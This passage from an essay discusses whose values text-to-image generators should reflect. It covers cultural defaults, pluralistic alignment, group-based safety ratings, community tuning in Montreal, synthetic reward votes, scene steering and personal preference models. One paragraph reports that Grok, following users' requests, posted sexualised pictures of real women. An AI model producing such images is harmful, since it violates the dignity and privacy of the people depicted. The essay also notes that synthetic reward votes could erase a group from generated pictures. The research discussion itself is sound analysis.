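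A generator's defaults may not impose values on anyone. A cinema in Bangkok that shows a French film doesn't impose French values on Thailand. A default is harder to avoid than a film, because the user didn't choose it and the viewer may not know it exists. Guo and colleagues argue that when developers rule out some kinds of picture in advance, users lose the chance to dissent. But users can override many defaults by typing a few words. Someone who asks for a teacher lecturing to a silent class, for example, will usually get that picture.

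The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If outsiders shouldn't impose their values, then a Californian company shouldn't choose values for Thai viewers, but it doesn't follow that the Thai majority should choose them for every Thai viewer.

Matching an image to its audience's values causes more problems when the audience and the people depicted belong to different groups. Surveys find more acceptance of unequal authority in Thailand than in the United States, so if a school in Bangkok ordered a poster of "an American classroom", matching the audience would show the American pupils as more deferential than they are. Americans could object that outsiders were imposing their values on a picture of American life. The London fundraiser's case is worse, because the donors are the audience and torn shirts may be what moves them to give. Matching works best when the user, the viewers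 and the people depicted all belong to one group, as with the Malawian teacher's poster for her own classroom.

India has minorities of its own. Indians who don't notice what is missing from pictures of Dalit life are outsiders to a Dalit family. If a generator shouldn't impose Californian values on Indians, it also shouldn't impose upper-caste values on Dalits, or the values of other Dalits on a Dalit woman who disagrees with them. Applied consistently, this argument supports matching a generator to each person's values rather than to each culture's.

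Some audiences also have norms that demean some of their members. If most people in a place think that a wife should stand while the men eat, a generator that followed their views would draw her standing. She might approve, but Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities adapt their wishes to what they can expect, so her approval is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there.

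This objection is easy to overuse. A guest who bows to an older host shows respect without being demeaned, and a company that treated all hierarchy as demeaning would again be imposing its own values. The argument for matching the audience supports following local customs by default. It is strongest for local pictures of local people, and it fails when a custom treats some of those people as worth less than others.

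### Requests, rights, neutrality and variety

A simpler rule is to do what the user asks. Guo and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that an image generator is a creative tool, and that a tool should extend its user's agency. They argue that the average taste a tuned model follows instead belongs to an imaginary person, not to any actual user.

The case for following the user is convincing for what the user specifies in a prompt, but value orientations mostly come from what the user leaves out. A generator could guess the rest from the user's earlier choices. Gabriel explains that this is risky because many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and some preferences are about how others should live. Following the user can also harm the people in the picture, who didn't make the request. For example, Grok was doing what users asked when it posted sexualised pictures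 of real women.

A shared minimum standard would protect those women whatever the user or the audience wanted. The argument for it is that people with different moralities can accept the same protections for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. The standard would then not be imposed on anyone, because everyone would already accept it. Gabriel's leading candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The response to Grok fits this idea well, since officials in Jakarta, London and Sacramento objected to the same thing.

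This minimum standard is low, though. Gabriel describes a trade-off in which rights not to be harmed have wide support but cover few situations, while rights to receive goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. An image of a teacher lecturing and an image of a teacher listening would both easily meet the standard.

Raising it brings the disagreement back. The United Nations' 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires governments to remove stereotyped roles for men and women from education, partly by revising textbooks, which presumably includes any generated pictures in them. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, but many added reservations, and the United States, where OpenAI and Google are based, hasn't ratified it. The convention also binds governments, not companies, and Gabriel notes that it's unclear how rights designed for the relationship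 between states and individuals translate into instructions for AI.

No single picture can be neutral if neutrality means favouring no value. That is a problem for a company that might prefer to be neutral because it thinks a business has no authority to rank its customers' values. For example, a picture of a teacher who half lectures and half listens is a compromise, and people who think teachers should lecture will see it as a concession to the other side. Even a simple pictogram reflects a convention about how women dress, since the woman on a toilet door usually wears a skirt.

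Political philosophers often ask for neutral reasons rather than neutral effects. A company could meet that standard by choosing at random between showing a teacher lecturing and showing a teacher listening, without judging either to be better. It would still have to decide which scenes to include in the random choice.

A draw of this kind produces variety across outputs. Where reasonable people differ, no single view should fill all the pictures, because viewers may take the scene they keep seeing for the only normal one. But a publisher who needs only one classroom picture still gets one view, chosen by chance. Variety also needs limits. Few people would want one classroom picture in twenty to show a beating, even though teachers in some schools do beat children.

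### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways for one AI system to serve people who disagree. They worked with language models but expected the definitions to apply to images too.

An Overton-pluralistic system gives every reasonable answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Developers could find that range by surveying people, grouping their answers and dropping those with too little support. An image generator would need several pictures to cover it, and a grid of pictures may give a view held by 5% of people as much space as one held by 60%. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if developers define the range badly, and suggest showing how much support each answer has.

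A steerable system faithfully reflects whatever culture, value or viewpoint the user names. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the output must not only change but also be faithful to what the user named. Adding snow outside every Finnish living room, for example, changes the images without representing Finland very faithfully. Sorensen and colleagues had already noted that a system may reduce people to a stereotype if the category is too broad. Somebody also has to decide which viewpoints the system should refuse to adopt.

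A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer about as often as some reference population would:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a kind of picture and $g$ is the population. $P_M$ is how often the model produces that kind of picture, and $P_H$ is how often the people in $g$ would. Applying the formula requires choosing $g$. In the doctors example, $g$ could be the world's doctors, a country's doctors or the training pictures. Equal shares and the society one hopes for don't correspond to any existing population. Choosing $g$ doesn't make the result fair, since the system will repeat a harmful view as often as the population holds it.

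Tuning seems to move language models away from this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared how models and people in several countries answered opinion surveys, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of answers match. In one version of Llama 2, tuning raised the distance from Americans from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from the Japanese from 0.40 to 0.55. The Americans and the Japanese were only 0.26 apart, so the tuned model was further from both countries than they were from each other, and wasn't simply American. Something similar may have happened to the image generators whose profile matched none of the four countries well.

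The same paper proposes scoring a system with a jury of people who are modelled separately. Somebody then has to combine the jurors' scores. For $n$ jurors with scores $j_1$ to $j_n$, one family of rules is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the unhappiest juror matters. (At $\alpha = 1$, the rule becomes the geometric mean.)

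Suppose six jurors score two pictures of a festival. Five give the first picture 1 and the sixth, who is Dalit, gives it 0.1, while all six give the second picture 0.7. The first picture wins on the average, by 0.85 to 0.70. The second wins by 0.70 to 0.68 with $\alpha = 1$, and by 0.70 to 0.10 with a very large $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ protects minorities, but it also lets anyone who scores everything near zero veto a picture. The formula also assumes that one person's 0.1 means the same as another's, which may not be true.

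### Who chooses the rule?

Somebody still has to choose $g$, $\alpha$ and the range of reasonable pictures. Gabriel discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society. If it were applied to image generators, they wouldn't know whether they were the London fundraiser, a donor or a parent in Malawi. They would probably let users have most of what they explicitly request, since any of them might turn out to be a user. They would probably also want protection for the people depicted, who didn't ask for the picture and can't correct it. But this is only a thought experiment, and whoever runs it tends to conclude that the people behind the veil would share their own views.

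Real votes avoid that weakness but have others. A vote on how generators should draw Japanese doctors could include the doctors, all Japanese adults or everyone who will see the pictures, and the vote can't settle who takes part. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which one majority prefers a lecture to a discussion, another prefers a discussion to group work, and a third prefers group work to a lecture.

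Disagreements about who should choose a generator's values often reflect an older disagreement about whether morality is universal or relative. Gabriel thinks this older disagreement matters less than it seems, because developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value. It does change the answers to some of the questions here, but not to the question of fact, since relativists and universalists can agree that 24.4% of Japan's doctors are women.

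Relativists and universalists differ over what is fair to depict. For a relativist, a moral claim is true only by the standards of some community. "It's unfair to draw the wife standing while the men eat" is therefore incomplete without saying whose standards apply, and it could be true by Swedish standards and false by those of the people in the picture. A universalist thinks some moral claims hold everywhere, so if the picture demeans the wife, local approval doesn't change that. But universalists don't have to think every value orientation has a right answer, and can accept, for example, that there is more than one decent way to run a classroom.

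Relativism cannot consistently support a universal rule that each community should decide for itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that a ban on interfering with another society's values is itself a moral rule for all societies, which is the kind of rule relativism was supposed to exclude. A consistent relativist can favour local control only by the standards of communities that value tolerance. That is little help when donors in London look at pupils in Malawi, because two sets of standards apply and relativism gives no reason to prefer either.

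Universalists can defend local control more firmly, for example by arguing that all people have a right to a say in how others portray them. Being right about morality doesn't by itself give anyone authority. A company might be correct that pupils do better when teachers listen, and still have no right to change how Thai classrooms are depicted. So a relativist and a universalist could well accept the same default for the teacher. They are more likely to disagree about the wife at dinner, because a universalist could say that a foreign company should not make standing her default pose, even if everyone at the table approves.

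## Methods for serving more than one set of values

A company that accepts more than one decent way to run a classroom still has to make its generator show more than one. It can change whom it asks for feedback, what it rewards in training, what it adds to the prompt, or how much it lets the user decide. Each method gives control to someone different.

### Ratings by group

Safety checks often average the scores of three to five raters per picture, which hides who objected. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a dataset that keeps this information. They analysed ratings from 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 generated pictures with their prompts and rated how harmful they found each pair on a five-point scale.

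Raters disagreed a lot about harm, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Group membership explains only a little of this disagreement. The chance that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only two (Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 28 to 43) had clearly more agreement among their own members than with outsiders, after the researchers corrected for testing so many groups.

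Small differences between groups of raters can still change whether a picture is judged safe. The researchers simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. They then counted the pictures that the group tended to mark as unsafe and the others as safe. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such pictures among the 450 about bias, or 5% to 6%. The rate for everyday pictures is probably lower, because the researchers picked pictures that had divided earlier raters.

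The main gain so far is that safety checks can catch more harmful pictures. Two automatic filters and raters trained in safety guidelines each missed many of the biased pictures that DIVE's raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't tune an image model on the ratings, so the effect of such tuning is unknown.

A company that used DIVE would also keep most of the control, since it would decide how many groups have to object before it blocks a picture. And the groups can leave out a relevant division. One prompt is "muslim drinking", but none of the groups is based on religion, so comparing them can't show whether Muslims object to the picture more than other people do.

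Using a language model in place of human raters would be cheaper, but it doesn't work well yet. When the researchers told a small model to answer as a member of a particular group, its scores correlated with that group's at only about 0.23, compared with 0.02 without the instruction. This method also stereotypes people by guessing their opinions from traits such as age and ethnicity.

### A model tuned in Montreal

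In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned an image model on local people's choices. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal, including a Congolese and an LGBTQ+ community centre. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, then reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants also wrote 440 prompts, and GPT-4o generated about 2,900 more.

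Eighteen people then compared pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL on up to three of the criteria at a time. The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the model. In about 2,100 new comparisons, participants preferred the tuned model's picture 700 times and the original model's 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. They therefore chose the tuned model's picture in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons.

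A neutral answer may mean that the person saw no difference between the pictures or liked both equally, so it doesn't show that groups disagreed. Mushkani and colleagues give no figure for how often groups disagreed, but they report that people with mobility problems typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety.

The tuning method needed one winner per pair of pictures, so the picture preferred on most criteria won. If someone preferred the left picture for comfort and invitingness but the right one for accessibility, the left one won. This rule serves wheelchair users poorly, because they can't enjoy comfortable benches in a square without a ramp. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it included ramps and multilingual signs only sometimes. Voting can't fully explain this, because a version the researchers tuned on accessibility alone added more stairs when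 they asked for a shopping mall with ramps.

In the thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a city should keep neutral and conflicting answers on record, as a sign that residents still have something to discuss, instead of forcing a single answer. Discussion seems to help residents agree. In another study in the thesis, 12 residents scored pictures of 20 streets alone, discussed them in small groups and then scored them together. Agreement was higher for the group scores on all four criteria, though it was still lower for inclusivity than for looks.

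Of the methods described here, this one gives the people affected the most control, because they chose the criteria as well as the winners. But 18 people can't represent a city of about two million. Two participants who joined after the workshops rated the tuned and original models about the same. This is weak evidence, but people who helped write the criteria may see them in the pictures when other residents wouldn't.

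The result is also only partly local, because the residents' choices adjusted a model that had already learned to draw streets from other people's pictures. If that model has seen few ramps, choosing between its pictures may not teach it to draw ramps, and training it on photographs of Montreal's ramps might work better.

### Votes that nobody cast

A developer can also make up the votes used to train a reward model. Cai and colleagues, who had traced gender preferences from raters to generated videos, made two sets of artificial votes. Each set covered 2.94 million pairs of generated pictures, one of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man always won in one set, and the woman always won in the other. They added about 538,000 pairs from an existing dataset, trained a reward model on each set, and used each reward model to tune a video model.

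Before tuning, 90% of the videos showed a man. The share rose to 98% with the reward model that favoured men and fell to 65% with the one that favoured women.

Neither set was balanced, and the researchers had a reason for that. A reward model that scores men and women equally gives the video model no reason to change its mix, so a model that shows men 90% of the time would continue to do so. Under the idealised tuning formula given earlier, getting from 90% to 50% takes a score gap of

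$$\beta \ln 9 \approx 2.2\beta$$

in favour of women. But if the model already shows men half the time for some activity, the same gap would reduce their share to 10%. The correction therefore has to fit each activity, and Cai and colleagues applied one rule to all 42 of theirs.

Part of the improvement in the average gender balance came from showing more women baking and sweeping, which were among the activities that the woman-favouring reward model moved towards women. The correction was also uneven between ethnic groups. Men still made up about 70% of the Black people in the videos but 55% of the East Asian people. A change of this size didn't require a specially built reward model, since tuning with the existing HPSv2.1 had lowered the men's share slightly further.

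Artificial votes are easy to produce because developers don't have to ask anyone. That is also the main objection to them, since the developer alone decides who wins. Cai and colleagues warn that the same method could remove a group from the pictures, and they advise developers to consult the people affected about what balance to aim for.

### Adding the missing scenes

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues changed the prompts and left the image model unmodified. They first classified the scenes that models draw for each value by setting, activity, social position and whether people are alone or together. For the 20 values with the least variety, they identified combinations of these features that a model seldom drew and had a language model describe scenes with those combinations. For success, which models usually drew as a man alone in an office, one such scene was "a group of people of different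 ages celebrating at home".

They tried two ways of supplying the scenes. The first adds the description to the prompt. The second leaves the user's words unchanged and alters the numbers that the text encoder produces from them:

$$\hat{c} = c_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda\, M \odot (c_{\text{scene}} - c_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $c_{\text{prompt}}$, $c_{\text{scene}}$ and $c_{\text{empty}}$ are the encodings of the prompt, the added scene and an empty prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. $M$ limits the change to the unused positions after the end of the prompt. The image model uses the altered encoding for the early steps, then goes back to the original for the details.

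For each value, the researchers combined 10 ordinary pictures with 40 steered ones, two for each of 20 scenes. The table gives the effective number of scenes, with an automatic beauty score in brackets.

| Image model | Ordinary prompt | Scene added to the prompt | Scene added to the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 (6.12) | 18.7 (6.10) | 21.5 (6.08) |
| Qwen-Image | 3.48 (6.18) | 25.0 (6.17) | 22.1 (6.17) |
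| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 (5.41) | 17.3 (4.04) | 22.2 (4.12) |

Most of this increase is built into the test. Suppose that a model draws all 20 supplied scenes as described and that each counts as a different scene, while the ten ordinary pictures all show the same one. The effective number is then

$$\frac{1}{20 \times 0.04^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 14$$

and if the ordinary pictures are as varied as FLUX.2's usually are, it rises to about 23. So the experiment mainly confirms that these models can draw neglected scenes once something describes them. (The first column is also an average over all the positive values. The 20 that the researchers steered presumably started lower.)

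Greater variety barely lowered the beauty scores of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, but it lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's score by about a quarter. The encoding method may also remove old associations better than adding the scene to the prompt. In the FLUX.2 examples the researchers looked at, formal clothes and grand settings seemed to remain more often when the scene was added to the prompt.

Simpler alternatives are to name a country or ask for variety. Lyu and colleagues found that naming a country shifts the values in the pictures, but the shift goes the same way each time, so it replaces one default with another. Prompt rewriters may also add clichés such as Swiss chalets.

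A request for variety leaves what varies up to the model, unless it specifies race or gender, as many do. Requests that specify race or gender made DALL·E 3's historical scenes less accurate. A written list of scenes can vary what people are doing and who they are with, which are more closely related to values. The three approaches have only been tested separately, with different prompts and measures, so they can't be properly ranked.

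The list could easily bring in new stereotypes, because a language model writes it, and language models also produce stereotypes, such as snow outside a Finnish living room. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues counted scenes but didn't ask viewers what they thought of them. Whoever picks the categories and the language model keeps control. Users see their original prompt with no sign that anything was added, and someone who wanted one picture of a successful person for a bank's website may not want a picture of a family party.

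### A scorer for each user

Personal preference models fit pictures to one user's taste rather than widening the range for everybody. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 generated pictures from around 200 people. They used these ratings, along with existing ones for photographs and artworks, to train PAMELA, which predicts how much a particular person will like a picture. It uses the picture, the prompt, the person's past ratings and details such as age and gender. A new user rates 15 pictures, and the software finds the five most similar people in its data.

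Given two pictures, PAMELA picked the one that a new user had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every user. A personal model is supposed to handle pairs on which two users have opposite preferences, where a shared score can do no better than guessing. PAMELA does worst on these pairs, picking correctly 61.4% of the time for existing users and 55.2% for new ones.

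The researchers also used PAMELA to tailor pictures to individual viewers. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev generated a picture from each, and PAMELA selected the best. The process ran for up to five rounds, so each result could take up to 100 trial pictures. In blind comparisons, pictures tailored to the viewer scored 1065 on an Elo scale, pictures tailored to somebody else 1038 and the originals 1016. These scores imply that viewers would choose their own tailored picture over the original about 57% of the time, and over another person's about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over the originals was therefore not personal. The test covered only six people's tastes.

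Other personal models represent taste differently. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers which qualities matter to a user from their past choices, then scores pictures on each quality. It gives its reasoning in words, so a user could in principle read and correct it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) presents a method that learns how much weight each user gives to several existing scores. The method predicted around 90% of new choices, but these came from simulated users whose preferences followed the same kind of formula, so real people will probably be harder to predict.

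Personalisation can also lead to stereotyping. When Maerten and colleagues tailored images to an age group instead of an individual, the images for younger people had stronger colours. A 20-year-old who prefers grey might have to correct for this.

A user may also stop seeing anything other than what they already like. Maerten and colleagues measured whether people liked the pictures, not whether the range they saw narrowed, but one of their checks suggests that it could. They ran the process twice for the same user, with a prompt about house plants against bare concrete, and both runs moved the plants to a mystical forest. The researchers take this as evidence that PAMELA has learned a stable taste, which seems right. It also means that this user will see many forests and have fewer chances to find out whether they like concrete.

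This hardly matters for lighting and scenery. PAMELA learns taste, and its ratings don't cover equality or restraint. But a similar model could learn that a user likes pictures of obedient pupils and then draw them whenever the user asks for a school, and the people depicted would have no say. The London fundraiser's clicks would train such a model to produce more torn shirts, which the donors would also see. Leaving one picture in every grid untailored would be a simple safeguard for the user, but it wouldn't help the families in Malawi.

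### Showing the rewritten prompt

Prompt rewriting is probably the easiest stage to let users control, because its output is text. A website could highlight what the rewriter added so that users can delete details they don't want, such as snow, and it could offer a switch that turns rewriting off. Some companies already offer programmers one or both of these options, so offering them to everyone should cost little.

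Jahani and colleagues' copying experiment suggests that a switch would mainly help users who have a particular picture in mind. But the participants never saw the rewrites, so the experiment can't show how much editing them would have helped.

Switching off the rewriter brings back the image model's own defaults, such as the unpaved streets in SDXL Lightning's pictures of India, so the results still aren't neutral. Short prompts also often give poorer results without the rewriter, and switching it off would disable any instruction to vary the people shown.

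Only users who notice a problem can use this control, and the people depicted have none. The Brazilian student might still think the snowy forest is typical, but displaying the rewritten prompt would at least show that the software added the forest.

### Who does the work, and who would rather be left out

Asking communities takes a lot of their time. DIVE's raters received $22.50 for a task that took an average of 37 minutes, or about $36 an hour. Paying the 637 people in the main analysis cost roughly $14,000, which is little for a large company. But the work can be unpleasant, since more than half of the pictures were in the sexual and violent categories, though the rating page hid each picture until the rater chose to look. The researchers in Montreal also paid their participants, who spent about four hours on each batch of comparisons as well as attending the workshops.

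Paying people for their input doesn't determine who controls the result. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops worried that companies would exploit communities for data and that communities would lose control of their shared cultural knowledge. They wanted companies to consult communities and also hire cultural experts for their development and evaluation teams. Employees can at least argue against a launch that someone paid for 37 minutes of their time will probably never hear about.

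Mushkani's thesis proposes that cities write protections into their contracts with AI suppliers, including access for audits, limits on extracting residents' data and clauses that end a system's use after a set time. This suits a city that is buying a planning tool, but not a village in Malawi that has no contract with OpenAI.

Consent is harder still, because participants can consent only for themselves. The Montreal participants gave written consent, but the other members of their communities didn't, and the tuned model also draws places for them. Some people don't want better pictures. The Indian participant who worried about generators copying kalamkari printing would be worse off with a model trained on good local examples, because it would copy the style more accurately.

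None of these methods gives such people what they want, because each has the generator draw something. Refusing would respect their wishes but go against those of people like the Rohingya man who wanted the generators to learn.
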